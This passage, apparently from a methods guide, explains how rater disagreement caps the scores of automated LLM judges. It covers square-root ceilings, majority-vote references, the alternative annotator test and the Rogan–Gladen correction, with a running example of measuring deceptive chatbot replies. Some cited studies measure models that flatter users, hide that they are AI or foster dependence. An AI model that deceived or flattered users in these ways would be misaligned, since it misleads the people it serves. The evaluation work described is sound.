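The same reasoning gives a first answer for the developer, whose raters chose among three labels. Suppose each rater is right with probability a and divides any errors evenly between the two wrong labels. They agree if both are right or both pick the same wrong label, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)² / 2. Setting this to 0.70 gives a = 0.83. A perfect judge would therefore match either rater on about 83% of the transcripts, with a kappa of about 0.70. These figures are approximate, partly because of sampling error. The 95% interval for the raters' own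 kappa ran from 0.41 to 0.60, and taking square roots gives a range of 0.64 to 0.77 for the perfect judge's kappa.

With only two raters, the developer also has to assume that they are equally accurate. In the yes-or-no example, 82% agreement could come from two raters who are each right 90% of the time, or from one who is right 98% of the time and another who is right 83%. In the unequal case, a perfect system would score 98% against the better rater and 83% against the other. A third rater removes the need for this assumption if all errors are independent and the labels are balanced. The square of the kappa ceiling for Rater A then equals kappa(A, B) × kappa(A, C) / kappa(B, C).

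When a behaviour is rare, a rater's errors sharply lower the score that even a perfect judge can get. The first section described 1,000 replies, 50 of them deceptive, and a rater who mislabels a random 10% and so flags 140. A perfect judge would flag the 50 deceptive replies, 45 of which the rater also flagged. Measured against this rater, the judge's accuracy and precision are both 90%, but its recall is only 45 / 140, or 32%. Two such raters would have a kappa of 0.25 with each other. The perfect judge's correlation (phi) with either of them is the square root of 0.25, or 0.50, and its kappa is only 0.43 because it flags fewer replies than the rater. A team that saw a judge miss two-thirds of the flagged replies would probably discard it, even though it had made no mistakes.

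### Systems that exceed rater agreement

Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), looked for the origin of the common claim that rater agreement sets an upper limit on machine performance. They quote six papers that make the claim, some by prominent researchers, and none cites a source for it. A professional literature search service could not find a source either, but it did find six papers describing 20 systems that had exceeded rater agreement. The systems' tasks included extracting facts from clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings of trials. In the lie-detection study, the human raters' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20.

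For these 20 systems, the median rater agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. If the figures had all been correlations, the ceiling would have been about √0.75 = 0.87, so scores of this size would not be surprising. But most of the papers compared a system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with an agreement figure. Boguslav and Cohen justify this comparison by arguing that F1 and kappa coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when raters mark phrases in a long text. For ordinary yes-or-no labels, the two can differ widely.

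The 20 systems disprove the claim as a strict rule, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails, because the service was looking for counterexamples. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen analysed, the median score was 0.138 below rater agreement. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the counterexamples are not noise, because system scores and rater agreement were strongly correlated. That is weak evidence, since an easy task raises both figures whether or not any system truly exceeded its raters.

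Simulations avoid these problems because the experimenter knows how every label arose. In the first experiment by Richie and colleagues, each item was a single number drawn from a bell curve. Two simulated raters said "yes" with a probability that rose smoothly with the number, from near 0 to near 1. Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) learned from the training labels and predicted the test labels. Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two raters and about 0.35 between the model and the raters.

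The two raters in this experiment followed identical rules, so their labels could equally have come from one person rating the same items twice. The result therefore also shows that test–retest consistency does not limit a system's score.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the setting less favourable to the model. They varied how consistent the raters were, gave them different thresholds for saying "yes", and let them use a second piece of information that the model never saw. In half the conditions, they also made the model's answers partly random. The model still exceeded rater agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Seven of the eight exceptions combined missing information with random answers. In the eighth, the model answered consistently, but the raters were highly consistent, had identical thresholds and relied heavily on the information the model lacked.

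The raters' different thresholds helped the model. If one rater is strict and the other lenient, a model that learns from both settles somewhere between them, so it agrees with each rater more than they agree with each other. A model can therefore exceed rater agreement without being accurate. If the strict rater had the right threshold, the model's threshold would be too lenient, but its agreement with each rater would still exceed their agreement with each other.

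The simulated items contained only one or two numbers, and the model had nearly the right form from the start. Real systems can go wrong in more ways, which may be why most of the systems that Boguslav and Cohen analysed fell short.

### Hard items lower the ceiling

In the first simulation, the square root of the raters' kappa was 0.40, but the model reached only 0.35, and more training would have improved it little. The square-root rule for yes-or-no labels holds only if each rater is equally likely to err on every item. But the simulated raters were almost certain about some items and close to guessing on others, where no system can reliably match them.

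Suppose a share p of raters would give the more common answer to a yes-or-no item, and that this answer is correct. Two raters chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a perfect system agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability p. The system's agreement rate is therefore higher by (1 − p) × (2p − 1), which is 0.08 when p is 0.9 and 0.125 when p is 0.75. The difference is zero when raters all give the same answer or split evenly.

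If every item were either obvious or a coin toss, the common claim would be exactly right. With half the items of each kind, two raters would agree on 75% of them, and a perfect system would also match each rater on 75%. With balanced yes-or-no labels and raters who respond independently to each item, the ceiling on a system's kappa with a rater lies between the raters' kappa and its square root. It is closer to the raters' kappa when disagreements cluster on hard items. For the developer's three labels, the same reasoning puts a perfect judge's expected score between 70% and 83%. A judge that scored 75% might therefore have considerable room to improve, or might already score as well as a perfect judge would.

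A team needs several labels per item to narrow that range. Suppose five people label each transcript. If they split 4 to 1 on most transcripts, the ceiling is near the top of the range. If they all agree on some transcripts and split almost evenly on the others, it is near the bottom.

### Certifying that a system is more accurate than its raters

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use similar reasoning to ask whether a system is more accurate than the people who labelled its test when nobody knows the true answers. They calculate the highest accuracy the average rater could have and the lowest accuracy the system could have. If the system's lowest possible accuracy is above the average rater's highest, the system is more accurate.

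How often two raters agree limits how accurate they can be. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. If one rater being right never makes the other less likely to be right, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. The accuracy of two equally accurate raters therefore cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate. For the raters who agree on 82% of items, the limit is √0.82 ≈ 90.6%, slightly above their actual accuracy of 90%.

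A system can gain credit by repeating a wrong reference label and lose credit by giving the right answer where the label is wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that, on mislabelled items, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the error. It then loses at least as much credit as it wrongly gains, so its score against the reference labels is a lower limit on its true accuracy.

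A perfect system tested against one of these raters would score 90%, below the 90.6% limit. Tested against the majority vote of three, it would score 97.2%, well above the limit. The method therefore needs reference labels that are more accurate than any single rater's.

To check their assumptions, Xu and colleagues asked ten online workers to pick the most common colour or shape in computer-generated images, for which the right answer was known, and both assumptions held. They then applied the method to published results from language systems from 2015 to 2020. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the limit for the average rater was 87.9% and the best system scored 91.9%. With 10,000 test items, they were more than 99.9% confident that this system was more accurate than the average rater. On a two-way sentiment test, the best system also exceeded the limit, scoring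 97.1% against 93.9%, but that test had only 1,821 items and their confidence was at most 62%. No system exceeded the limit on a five-way version of the test.

These limits are averages over pairs of different raters, and they are only approximate when some raters are more accurate than others. A more cautious calculation also counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. It gave limits of 90.4% and 96.0%, and the two best systems still scored above them.

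"Superhuman" here means more accurate than the average person who supplied the labels, which is easier to achieve if those people were hurried or inexpert. The assumption about mislabelled items is also less likely to hold for language than for coloured shapes. People who count shapes make slips, but they seldom share a wrong idea of what a square is. A system trained on raters' labels for sentiment or deception may learn and repeat their misconceptions. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted answers, where possible, to test the assumption.

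### Mistakes that raters share

The square-root rule fails badly when raters make the same mistake. Raters who count every false statement as deceptive, as in the first section's example, can have a kappa of 1, and the rule then gives a ceiling of 100%. If 10 of 100 replies contain honest errors, a judge that applied the correct definition would score 90% against their labels, while one that shared the raters' misunderstanding would score 100%.

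Most real data probably contain a mixture of shared and independent errors. The table compares two pairs of raters. Each rater answers about 90% of balanced yes-or-no items correctly. The raters in the second pair make the same mistake on 5% of items, and the rest of their errors are independent.

| | All errors independent | Same mistake on 5% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 90.5% |
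| Ceiling implied by the square-root rule | 90% | 95% |
| Actual score of a perfect system against one rater | 90% | 90% |
| Actual score of a perfect system against a majority of three | 97.2% | 94.2% |

The shared mistake makes the labels look better, but the perfect system's score is no higher against one rater and three points lower against the majority. Adding more raters with the same misconception could not raise its score above 95%.

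Shared mistakes can also reverse a ranking. A second system that repeats the raters' shared mistakes on 5% of items and gets everything else right has a true accuracy of 95%. Against one of these raters it would also score 95%, five points more than the perfect system. Agreement between the raters does not reveal this, so detecting it takes a standard that does not come from them, such as replies whose truth the developer can establish from system logs.

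### What label errors do to comparisons between systems

Independent errors leave the better system ahead on average, but they shrink its lead. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, express this for yes-or-no labels as:

measured gap = (2q − 1) × true gap

Here q is the probability that a label is correct. The formula follows from the items on which two systems give different answers. On each of these items, one system must be right, and it gets the point if the label is correct. Otherwise the other system gets the point.

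With labels that are 90% accurate, a system whose true accuracy is 90% scores 82%, and one whose true accuracy is 85% scores 78%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4. The number of items needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to 1 / gap², so the test needs about 1.6 times as many items (1 / 0.8²). If the two systems' errors are unrelated, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would need about 680 items with perfect labels and 1,070 with 90% accurate labels. Labels that are only 70% accurate would shrink the gap to 2 points and require more than six times as many items as perfect labels.

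Differences between scores close to the ceiling cannot be interpreted. With labels that are 90% accurate, the expected score is 0.1 + 0.8 × true accuracy. A score of 89% corresponds to a true accuracy of 98.75%, and a score of 91% to 101.25%, which is impossible. On 500 items, each score would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a perfect system could easily get either score by chance. A score clearly above the ceiling would mean that the labels were better than the developer thought or that the system was reproducing the raters' mistakes, and neither is a reason to prefer that system to one that scored 89%.

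The formula also requires the labels to be equally accurate whichever system is right. Dorner and Hardt show that the better system is still expected to score higher if the labels are at least as accurate on items that only it gets right as on items that only the worse system gets right. This condition can fail if the worse system trained on part of the test set and learned the label errors there. It also fails in the example with the shared mistake, where the labels are wrong on every item on which the two systems differ.

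### More raters per item

Combining several independent labels reduces random error and raises the ceiling. The table gives the expected score of a perfect system on balanced yes-or-no items when the reference label is a majority vote.

| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement between two raters | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
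| 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |

With good raters, three or five labels per item bring the ceiling close to 100%. Weak raters need many more, and a team whose raters are right only 70% of the time would probably gain more from clearer instructions than from more labels. The table also overstates the ceiling for hard items, because an eleventh label adds almost nothing when people are evenly divided on a reply.

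For numerical scores, the reliability of an average of k ratings is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between two raters. The ceiling on a model's correlation with that average is the square root of the reliability. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of software that marks language learners' speech, had scores from 80 raters for 140 recordings. The estimated reliability of one rater's fluency scores was 0.371, which gives a ceiling of 0.61. For the average of all 80 raters, the reliability was 0.979 and the ceiling 0.99. Averaging five raters would have given a ceiling of 0.86.

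*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports two separate limits on correlation with its 80-rater average. A typical rater reaches 0.62 when compared with the average of the others, and the most any predictor could reach is 0.99. A system can therefore exceed a typical rater's score and still be far below the maximum. When papers call both limits a "human ceiling", it is hard to tell whether a system has matched a person or reached the highest score possible.

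An average is also easier to match than an individual rater. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge correlated better with the average of 16 experts than the experts did with one another. Much of that advantage could come from averaging away the experts' individual errors. A fairer test compares both the judge and a small group of raters with the average of the remaining raters. By this method, the judge in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) was equivalent to about two raters.

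### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Most teams can afford only a fixed number of labels, so using more raters per item means labeling fewer items. The right balance depends on what the team wants to learn.

Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for large budgets when the only goal is to find which of two systems is more accurate on yes-or-no items. With three labels per item, the same budget covers a third as many items, which makes the sampling error √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large. If each label is correct with probability q, the majority vote widens the measured gap between the systems by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. In the running example, labeling 1,500 items once each would show the 5-point gap as 4 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Labeling 500 items three times each would show it as 4.7 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points.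 Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of smaller budgets, accuracies and gaps, and one label per item was always better.

Dorner and Hardt list exceptions that matter for AI evaluations. One label per item is a poor choice if the team needs a system's actual error rate, which is often the purpose of a safety test. It may also be wasteful if the items are expensive, such as transcripts of an agent working for hours. And the theorem does not cover labels that systematically favour the worse system. They advise collecting several labels per item for a small initial sample, using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of raters, and then labelling each remaining item once.

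Some evaluations aim to capture the spread of human opinion as well as the most common answer. If 55% of people find one comment toxic and 95% find another toxic, a majority vote gives both the same label. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated such evaluations by fitting probability distributions to real labels for toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. One simulated model answered exactly as the human population did, and a second was a slightly corrupted copy. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test could distinguish the two models. The accuracy metric compares majority answers, while the total variation metric compares the full split of answers on each item.

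| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels (labels per item) | Total variation: total labels (labels per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES, chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code, offensiveness | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two labels per item were best in four of the five cases. With 2,500 labels in total from the toxicity distribution, the better model scored better in 86% of simulations with one label per item, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. For total variation, the smallest budgets all had at least 40 labels per item.

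A real study should not copy the entries for total variation. A budget of 1,000 labels at 120 per item covers about eight comments, and 250 labels at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items were enough because the simulated flaw affected every item equally. Real systems tend to fail on particular kinds of item, and a test with eight comments could miss them all. The researchers acknowledge that they did not collect new data to check their results.

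In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this work for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. When the goal is to match the majority, they recommend adding items rather than raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. This is compatible with Dorner and Hardt's theorem because the theorem concerns systems with fixed answers to yes-or-no questions. In the simulations, the models' answers to each item also varied, so extra responses reduced randomness from both the models and the raters.

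All these budgets may be too small, because they were calculated as if each label came from a different person. In practice one person labels many items, and a strict or lenient rater affects all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real labels while preserving which ones came from the same person. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping those batches together raised the smallest adequate budget for accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500, and for several other metrics from 500 to 1,000.

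The best number of labels per item also changed with the method. For accuracy on the chatbot-safety data, 1,000 labels with one per item worked best in the 2025 simulation. The 2026 study needed 5,000 labels with 40 per item, even when its analysis left out which rater supplied each label. One label per item is therefore a good starting point for ranking systems on clear yes-or-no questions, but a much less certain one for subjective questions.

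The developer collected 400 labels on 200 transcripts, two for each. If the only aim had been to choose between two candidate judges, labeling 400 transcripts once each would probably have been better. But the developer could not then have measured agreement between the raters, and so could not have estimated the ceiling or noticed that they disagreed about which transcripts were impossible to judge. As a compromise, both raters could label 100 transcripts and divide another 200 between them. This uses the same 400 labels, covers 300 transcripts and still provides an estimate of agreement, though a less precise one.

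## Comparing an automated judge with human raters

The developer has two raters' labels and wants to know whether an LLM judge can do the rest of the labelling. The usual check measures how often the judge agrees with a human rater and how often the raters agree with each other on the same items. If the two rates are close, the developer treats the judge as roughly equivalent to another rater.

Comparing automated judges with human raters became standard practice after Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench in 2023, a set of 80 two-turn questions for which people and GPT-4 picked the better of two chatbot answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. In GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with them on 66%.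 In HealthBench, also released by OpenAI in 2025, GPT-4.1 decides whether medical answers meet criteria that physicians wrote. Measured against physicians' labels, it scored higher than the average physician in five of seven subject areas.

### Agreement in recent evaluations

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 language models flatter users, hide that they are AI or encourage emotional dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each response against a written requirement, such as not directing unsolicited praise at the user. To check the judge, six members of the research group labelled 90 responses, with two raters assigned to each. The judge's kappa with the raters was 0.71, and the raters' kappa with each other was 0.76. Sampling error alone could move the second figure by about 0.13 in either direction, so 90 responses are too few to show whether the judge was worse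 than the raters.

In a larger check, Huang and colleagues collected labels for 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine requirements. Kappa between the human raters barely changed, at 0.73, but Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell to 0.65. Kappa for two alternative judges fell further, from 0.72 to 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.60 to 0.44 for GPT-5.4.

Agreement also varied widely between requirements, which the overall figures don't show. On flattery, the human raters agreed with each other on 90% of responses, but the three judges agreed with them on only 70%, 65% and 65%. On tactics that prolong a conversation, the human raters agreed on 95%, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them on 57.5%. These are rough estimates, since one response changes the human figure by five points. Still, flattery was one of the benchmark's most common violations, at 54% across all models, and that rate depends on a judgement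 all three judges made poorly.

The ranking of the 26 models hardly changed when either of the other judges did the scoring, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. This gives some reassurance about the order of the models, but it is weaker evidence that the judges were right, because judges that made the same errors in scoring flattery would also produce similar rankings.

An automated judge sometimes agrees with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about recent additions to the game Minecraft that were missing from the documents available to them. The judge, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, sorted the responses by whether the model admitted not knowing, denied that the addition existed, or answered anyway. Three students labelled 70 of these responses. The average kappa was 0.57 between students and 0.74 between the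 judge and the students. The students also scored 30 answers to other questions as correct, partly correct or wrong. Weighted kappa was 0.42 between students and 0.66 between the students and the automated scores.

A judge that makes few errors should produce this pattern. But the accuracy comparison also gave the automated side an advantage. The automated score was the average of three judges, rounded to the nearest half point, whereas each student scored alone. The students also differed mainly in leniency, which helps any judge whose standard falls between theirs. With only 30 answers, the 95% intervals for the two kappas overlap (0.21 to 0.62 and 0.50 to 0.79).

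Agreement also depends on which items are compared. Thakur and colleagues sampled equal numbers of responses from each of the judge's three categories, and equal numbers of answers with low, middling and high automated scores. They note that agreement on this balanced set may differ from agreement on everything the models wrote. Most of the disagreements about response type involved nine responses that first said the answer was missing and then denied that the item existed. The study's main measure counts only admissions of ignorance, so it depends on how the judge classifies such responses.

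In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to mark explanations of how small neural networks work. Two people also rated four AI systems' explanations of 17 network components and of the 10 tasks the networks performed. Kappa between the two people was 0.83 for components and 0.96 for tasks. Kappa between the judges and the people was 0.76 for components and 0.80 for tasks, but this was calculated from the lower of two judges' scores and the lower of the two people's scores. It therefore supports the combined judge score and is only weak evidence about either judge alone.

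The table also gives the expected kappa for a perfect judge, which is roughly the square root of the human raters' kappa with each other if their errors are independent.

| Study and task | Between people | Judge with people | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Thakur and colleagues, response type | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
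| Thakur and colleagues, accuracy | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Khan and colleagues, components | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Khan and colleagues, tasks | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The two people almost never disagreed on the task with the highest judge kappa, 0.80, so the judges clearly had room to improve there. The Minecraft judges have lower kappas but are about as close to the students' labels as any judge could be. Because the samples are small and the square-root rule is approximate, small differences between the last two columns are not meaningful.

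### How an averaged reference flatters a judge

A judge can appear to beat human raters because it is compared with their majority vote, while they are compared with each other. Suppose three raters are each right on 90% of balanced yes-or-no items, a judge is right on 85%, and all four make independent errors. Any two raters agree on 82% of items, and the judge, which is less accurate than all three, agrees with any one of them on 78%. The raters' majority vote is right on 97.2% of items, and the judge agrees with it on 83%. If a paper reported that 83% next to the raters' 82%, the judge would seem to have exceeded human agreement.

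This happened with real labels in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026). Three people and five LLM judges scored 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. One score, task quality, measured whether an answer met requirements that a reader could check. On this score, the average correlation was 0.474 between two people and 0.418 between a judge and one person. When the researchers compared the judges with the average of the three people's scores, the correlation rose to 0.519, above the correlation between two people, although none of the individual scores had changed.

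A short formula predicts the increase. If r is the correlation between two raters and the raters' scores are equally spread out, then:

correlation with the average of k raters = correlation with one rater × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With three raters and r = 0.474, the multiplier is 1.24, and 0.418 × 1.24 = 0.519, so averaging accounts for the whole increase. On this dataset, any judge whose correlation with a single rater was above 0.38 would have appeared to beat human agreement. With ten raters, the threshold would have been 0.34.

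To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one rater and compared both that rater and the judges with the average of the other two raters. They report the results as angles, which convert to correlations of about 0.55 for the held-out rater and 0.49 for the judges. The best of the five judges reached 0.57, so one judge matched the human raters on task quality, although picking the best of five after seeing the results slightly overstates its agreement with them.

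On the two more subjective scores, the judges agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other, even before this adjustment. For the quality of the language, the correlation was 0.357 between two people and 0.207 between a judge and a person. For hallucinations, it was 0.364 and 0.239. The judges' correlations with each other were almost the same as those between people, at 0.356 for language and 0.349 for hallucinations. This means the judges were scoring something consistently, but it only partly matched what the people were scoring. Adding more judges is unlikely to fix this if they all share the same errors.

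### The alternative annotator test

Even a fair comparison doesn't show how close a judge must be to human raters before it can replace them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with an explicit pass mark. The test needs at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The test leaves out one rater at a time, say Rater C. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as C, and what share gave the same label as the judge. The judge's advantage probability is the share of items on which it matches at least as many of the remaining raters as C does, and C's advantage probability is the share on which C matches at least as many as the judge does. Ties count for both, so the two probabilities can add up to more than 1.

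Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test gives it an allowance, written ε. The judge wins against C if a significance test supports this inequality:

judge's advantage probability > C's advantage probability − ε

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained non-experts, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the comparison for every rater and adjusts for the number of tests. The winning rate is the share of raters the judge wins against, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

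A judge can win against a rater who did better. Suppose the judge matches the other raters better than rater C on 12 of 100 items, C matches them better on 18, and the two tie on 70. The advantage probabilities are then 0.82 for the judge and 0.88 for C. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to exceed 0.68, and its score is significantly higher (p ≈ 0.006). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to exceed 0.78, and the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.23). Passing the test therefore means that, for at least half the raters, the judge is either as good as the rater or worse by no more than the allowance.

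Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024 on ten datasets, which included restaurant reviews, climate journalism and images of skin lesions. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench and SummEval, a collection of expert ratings of machine-written summaries. When the prompt included four labelled examples, two models also passed on SummEval, on average across repeated samples.

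No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset that made LLM judges popular. GPT-4o had an average advantage probability of 0.77 both on MT-Bench and on a set of replies to young LGBT people, where it passed. Each rater labelled about 82 items on average in MT-Bench and 640 in the other set, so a shortage of data probably explains part of the difference in results. A judge can fail because it is poor, because there are too few items, or because the raters are too inconsistent for the test to detect anything.

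The allowance has a large effect on the result. In an analysis of four of the models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore fix the allowance before they see the results. The suggested values are also highest when the raters are experts, because experts cost the most. A safety team that uses experts because mistakes are dangerous may want a much smaller allowance, and Calderon and colleagues accept any value with a reasonable justification.

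Rare labels cause another problem. In SummEval, 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. A judge that scored every item 5 would tie with the left-out rater so often that it would pass. Mistral-v3 almost always gave a 5, and it had the highest average advantage probability of any model on SummEval, even though its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. Similarly, a judge that never flagged deception could pass on a sample with very little of it. A weighted version of the test addresses this by making rare labels count more. If the majority labels 5% of items deceptive, each of those items counts 19 times as much as an honest one.

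Under the ordinary test for labels, a judge does best by always repeating the raters' majority vote. The test can therefore show that a judge is an acceptable substitute for a rater from a particular group, but it can't show that the group is right. Inconsistent raters are also easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the raters agree with each other. For teams with a single trusted expert, they describe a version of the test that checks whether the judge or a non-expert matches the expert better.

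### Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGE'S VERDICT*, compared 54 models with the range of agreement found among human raters. Three trained raters scored 1,994 answers to factual, technical and business questions as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with a reference answer. Their average kappa with each other was 0.801. A model first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the raters' average score, which 36 models did. The researchers then calculated:

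z = (judge's average kappa with the raters − average kappa between raters) / standard deviation of the kappas between raters

They called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 9 fell below the human range. The kappa step is useful because a judge that is always too harsh can correlate highly with human scores while rarely matching them.

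The boundaries between the categories are fragile. Three raters form only three pairs, so the standard deviation that sets the boundaries comes from three numbers, which are not independent because each rater belongs to two pairs. GPT-4.5 had a kappa of 0.806 and counted as human-like, while Bagel 34B had a kappa of 0.804 and counted as super-consistent. This can happen because the human average used in the formula varied with the model under test. No model would be super-consistent if the cut-off were 1.5 instead of 1, and six would be if it were 0.5.

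The name "super-consistent" also overstates the results. The judges' highest kappa was 0.813, barely above the human average, whereas a perfect judge could have reached about 0.89 if the raters' errors were independent. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high agreement could reflect either reliability or oversimplified judgements.

The benchmark shows that many models can compare an answer with a reference about as consistently as trained people can. Deciding whether a reply is deceptive or flattering is much harder, and the judge usually has no reference answer, so a team that wants a judge for deception needs to test it on that task.

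### Correcting a judge's count

Neither test shows whether a judge flags too many items or too few. If a team knows the judge's error rates, however, it can correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of truly deceptive replies that the judge flags (the same thing as recall), and specificity is the share of honest replies that it leaves unflagged. The judge's flags are a mixture of deceptive replies it caught and honest ones it flagged by mistake:

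flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge flags 20% of a chatbot's replies as deceptive and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected estimate of the share that are deceptive is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or 14.3%. In 1,000 replies, about 143 would be deceptive. The judge would catch 114 of them and wrongly flag 86 of the 857 honest replies, for a total of 200 flagged replies.

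A team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of items that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), apply the correction to LLM judges and calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. Including this uncertainty can make the interval much wider. Suppose the developer's judge labels 1,000 replies, and the calibration set contains 100 deceptive and 100 honest replies. The 95% interval around 14.3% is roughly 11% to 18% if the developer treats the error rates as exact, but roughly 6% to 22% if the calculation includes their uncertainty.

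Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating specificity. Honest replies are much more common than deceptive ones, so even a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many replies. A calibration set with 150 honest and 50 deceptive replies would narrow the interval slightly, to about 7–21%. Lee and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing this split.

The correction works badly when the judge is weak. As sensitivity and specificity approach the level of guessing, the denominator approaches zero, and small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. The estimate can also be negative. If the judge in the example had flagged only 8% of replies, the formula would give −2.9%, because a 10% false-alarm rate would predict more flags than that even if every reply were honest. A team would normally report this as zero, but it may also mean that the estimated error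 rates don't apply to these replies.

The judge's error rates can differ between chatbots, for example if one writes in a style that the judge tends to mistake for deception. Suppose the judge flags 20% of replies from each of two chatbots. If its sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for the first and 0.95 for the second, the corrected rates are 14.3% and 20%. Using a single correction for several kinds of behaviour causes the same problem. Huang and colleagues found that their main judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of labels for invented personal details and 70% for flattery, so error rates averaged over all nine requirements would be inaccurate for both.

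A team also has to account for how it chose the calibration items. If it picks equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, as in the Minecraft study's sampling by category, the sample directly gives the share of each group that is deceptive, not sensitivity or specificity. In the example, 57.1% of flagged replies and 3.6% of unflagged replies are deceptive, so the true rate is 0.20 × 0.571 + 0.80 × 0.036 = 14.3%, as before. Both shares depend on how common deception is, so the team can't reuse them for a chatbot that deceives more or less often.

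### Why a correction still depends on human labels

A judge corrected for bias can reduce the number of human labels a team needs, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on this reduction in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (ICLR 2025). If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can cut the number of human labels by more than half. Teams often face this limit when they test a new model that is stronger than any available judge.

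For example, suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 questions wrong. The judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones, so it is right 90% of the time, the same as the model. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44. Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, a team would still need 1 − 0.44 = 56% as many human labels as it would without the judge to estimate the model's accuracy with the same precision.

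The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, so any errors in them affect the corrected rate. Suppose 1,000 replies include 100 deceptive ones and 100 honest mistakes, and the raters wrongly count every false statement as deceptive. A perfect judge flags only the 100 deceptive replies, or 10%. That is half of the 200 replies the raters labelled deceptive, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 0.5 and its specificity is 1. The corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.5 = 20%, twice the true rate.

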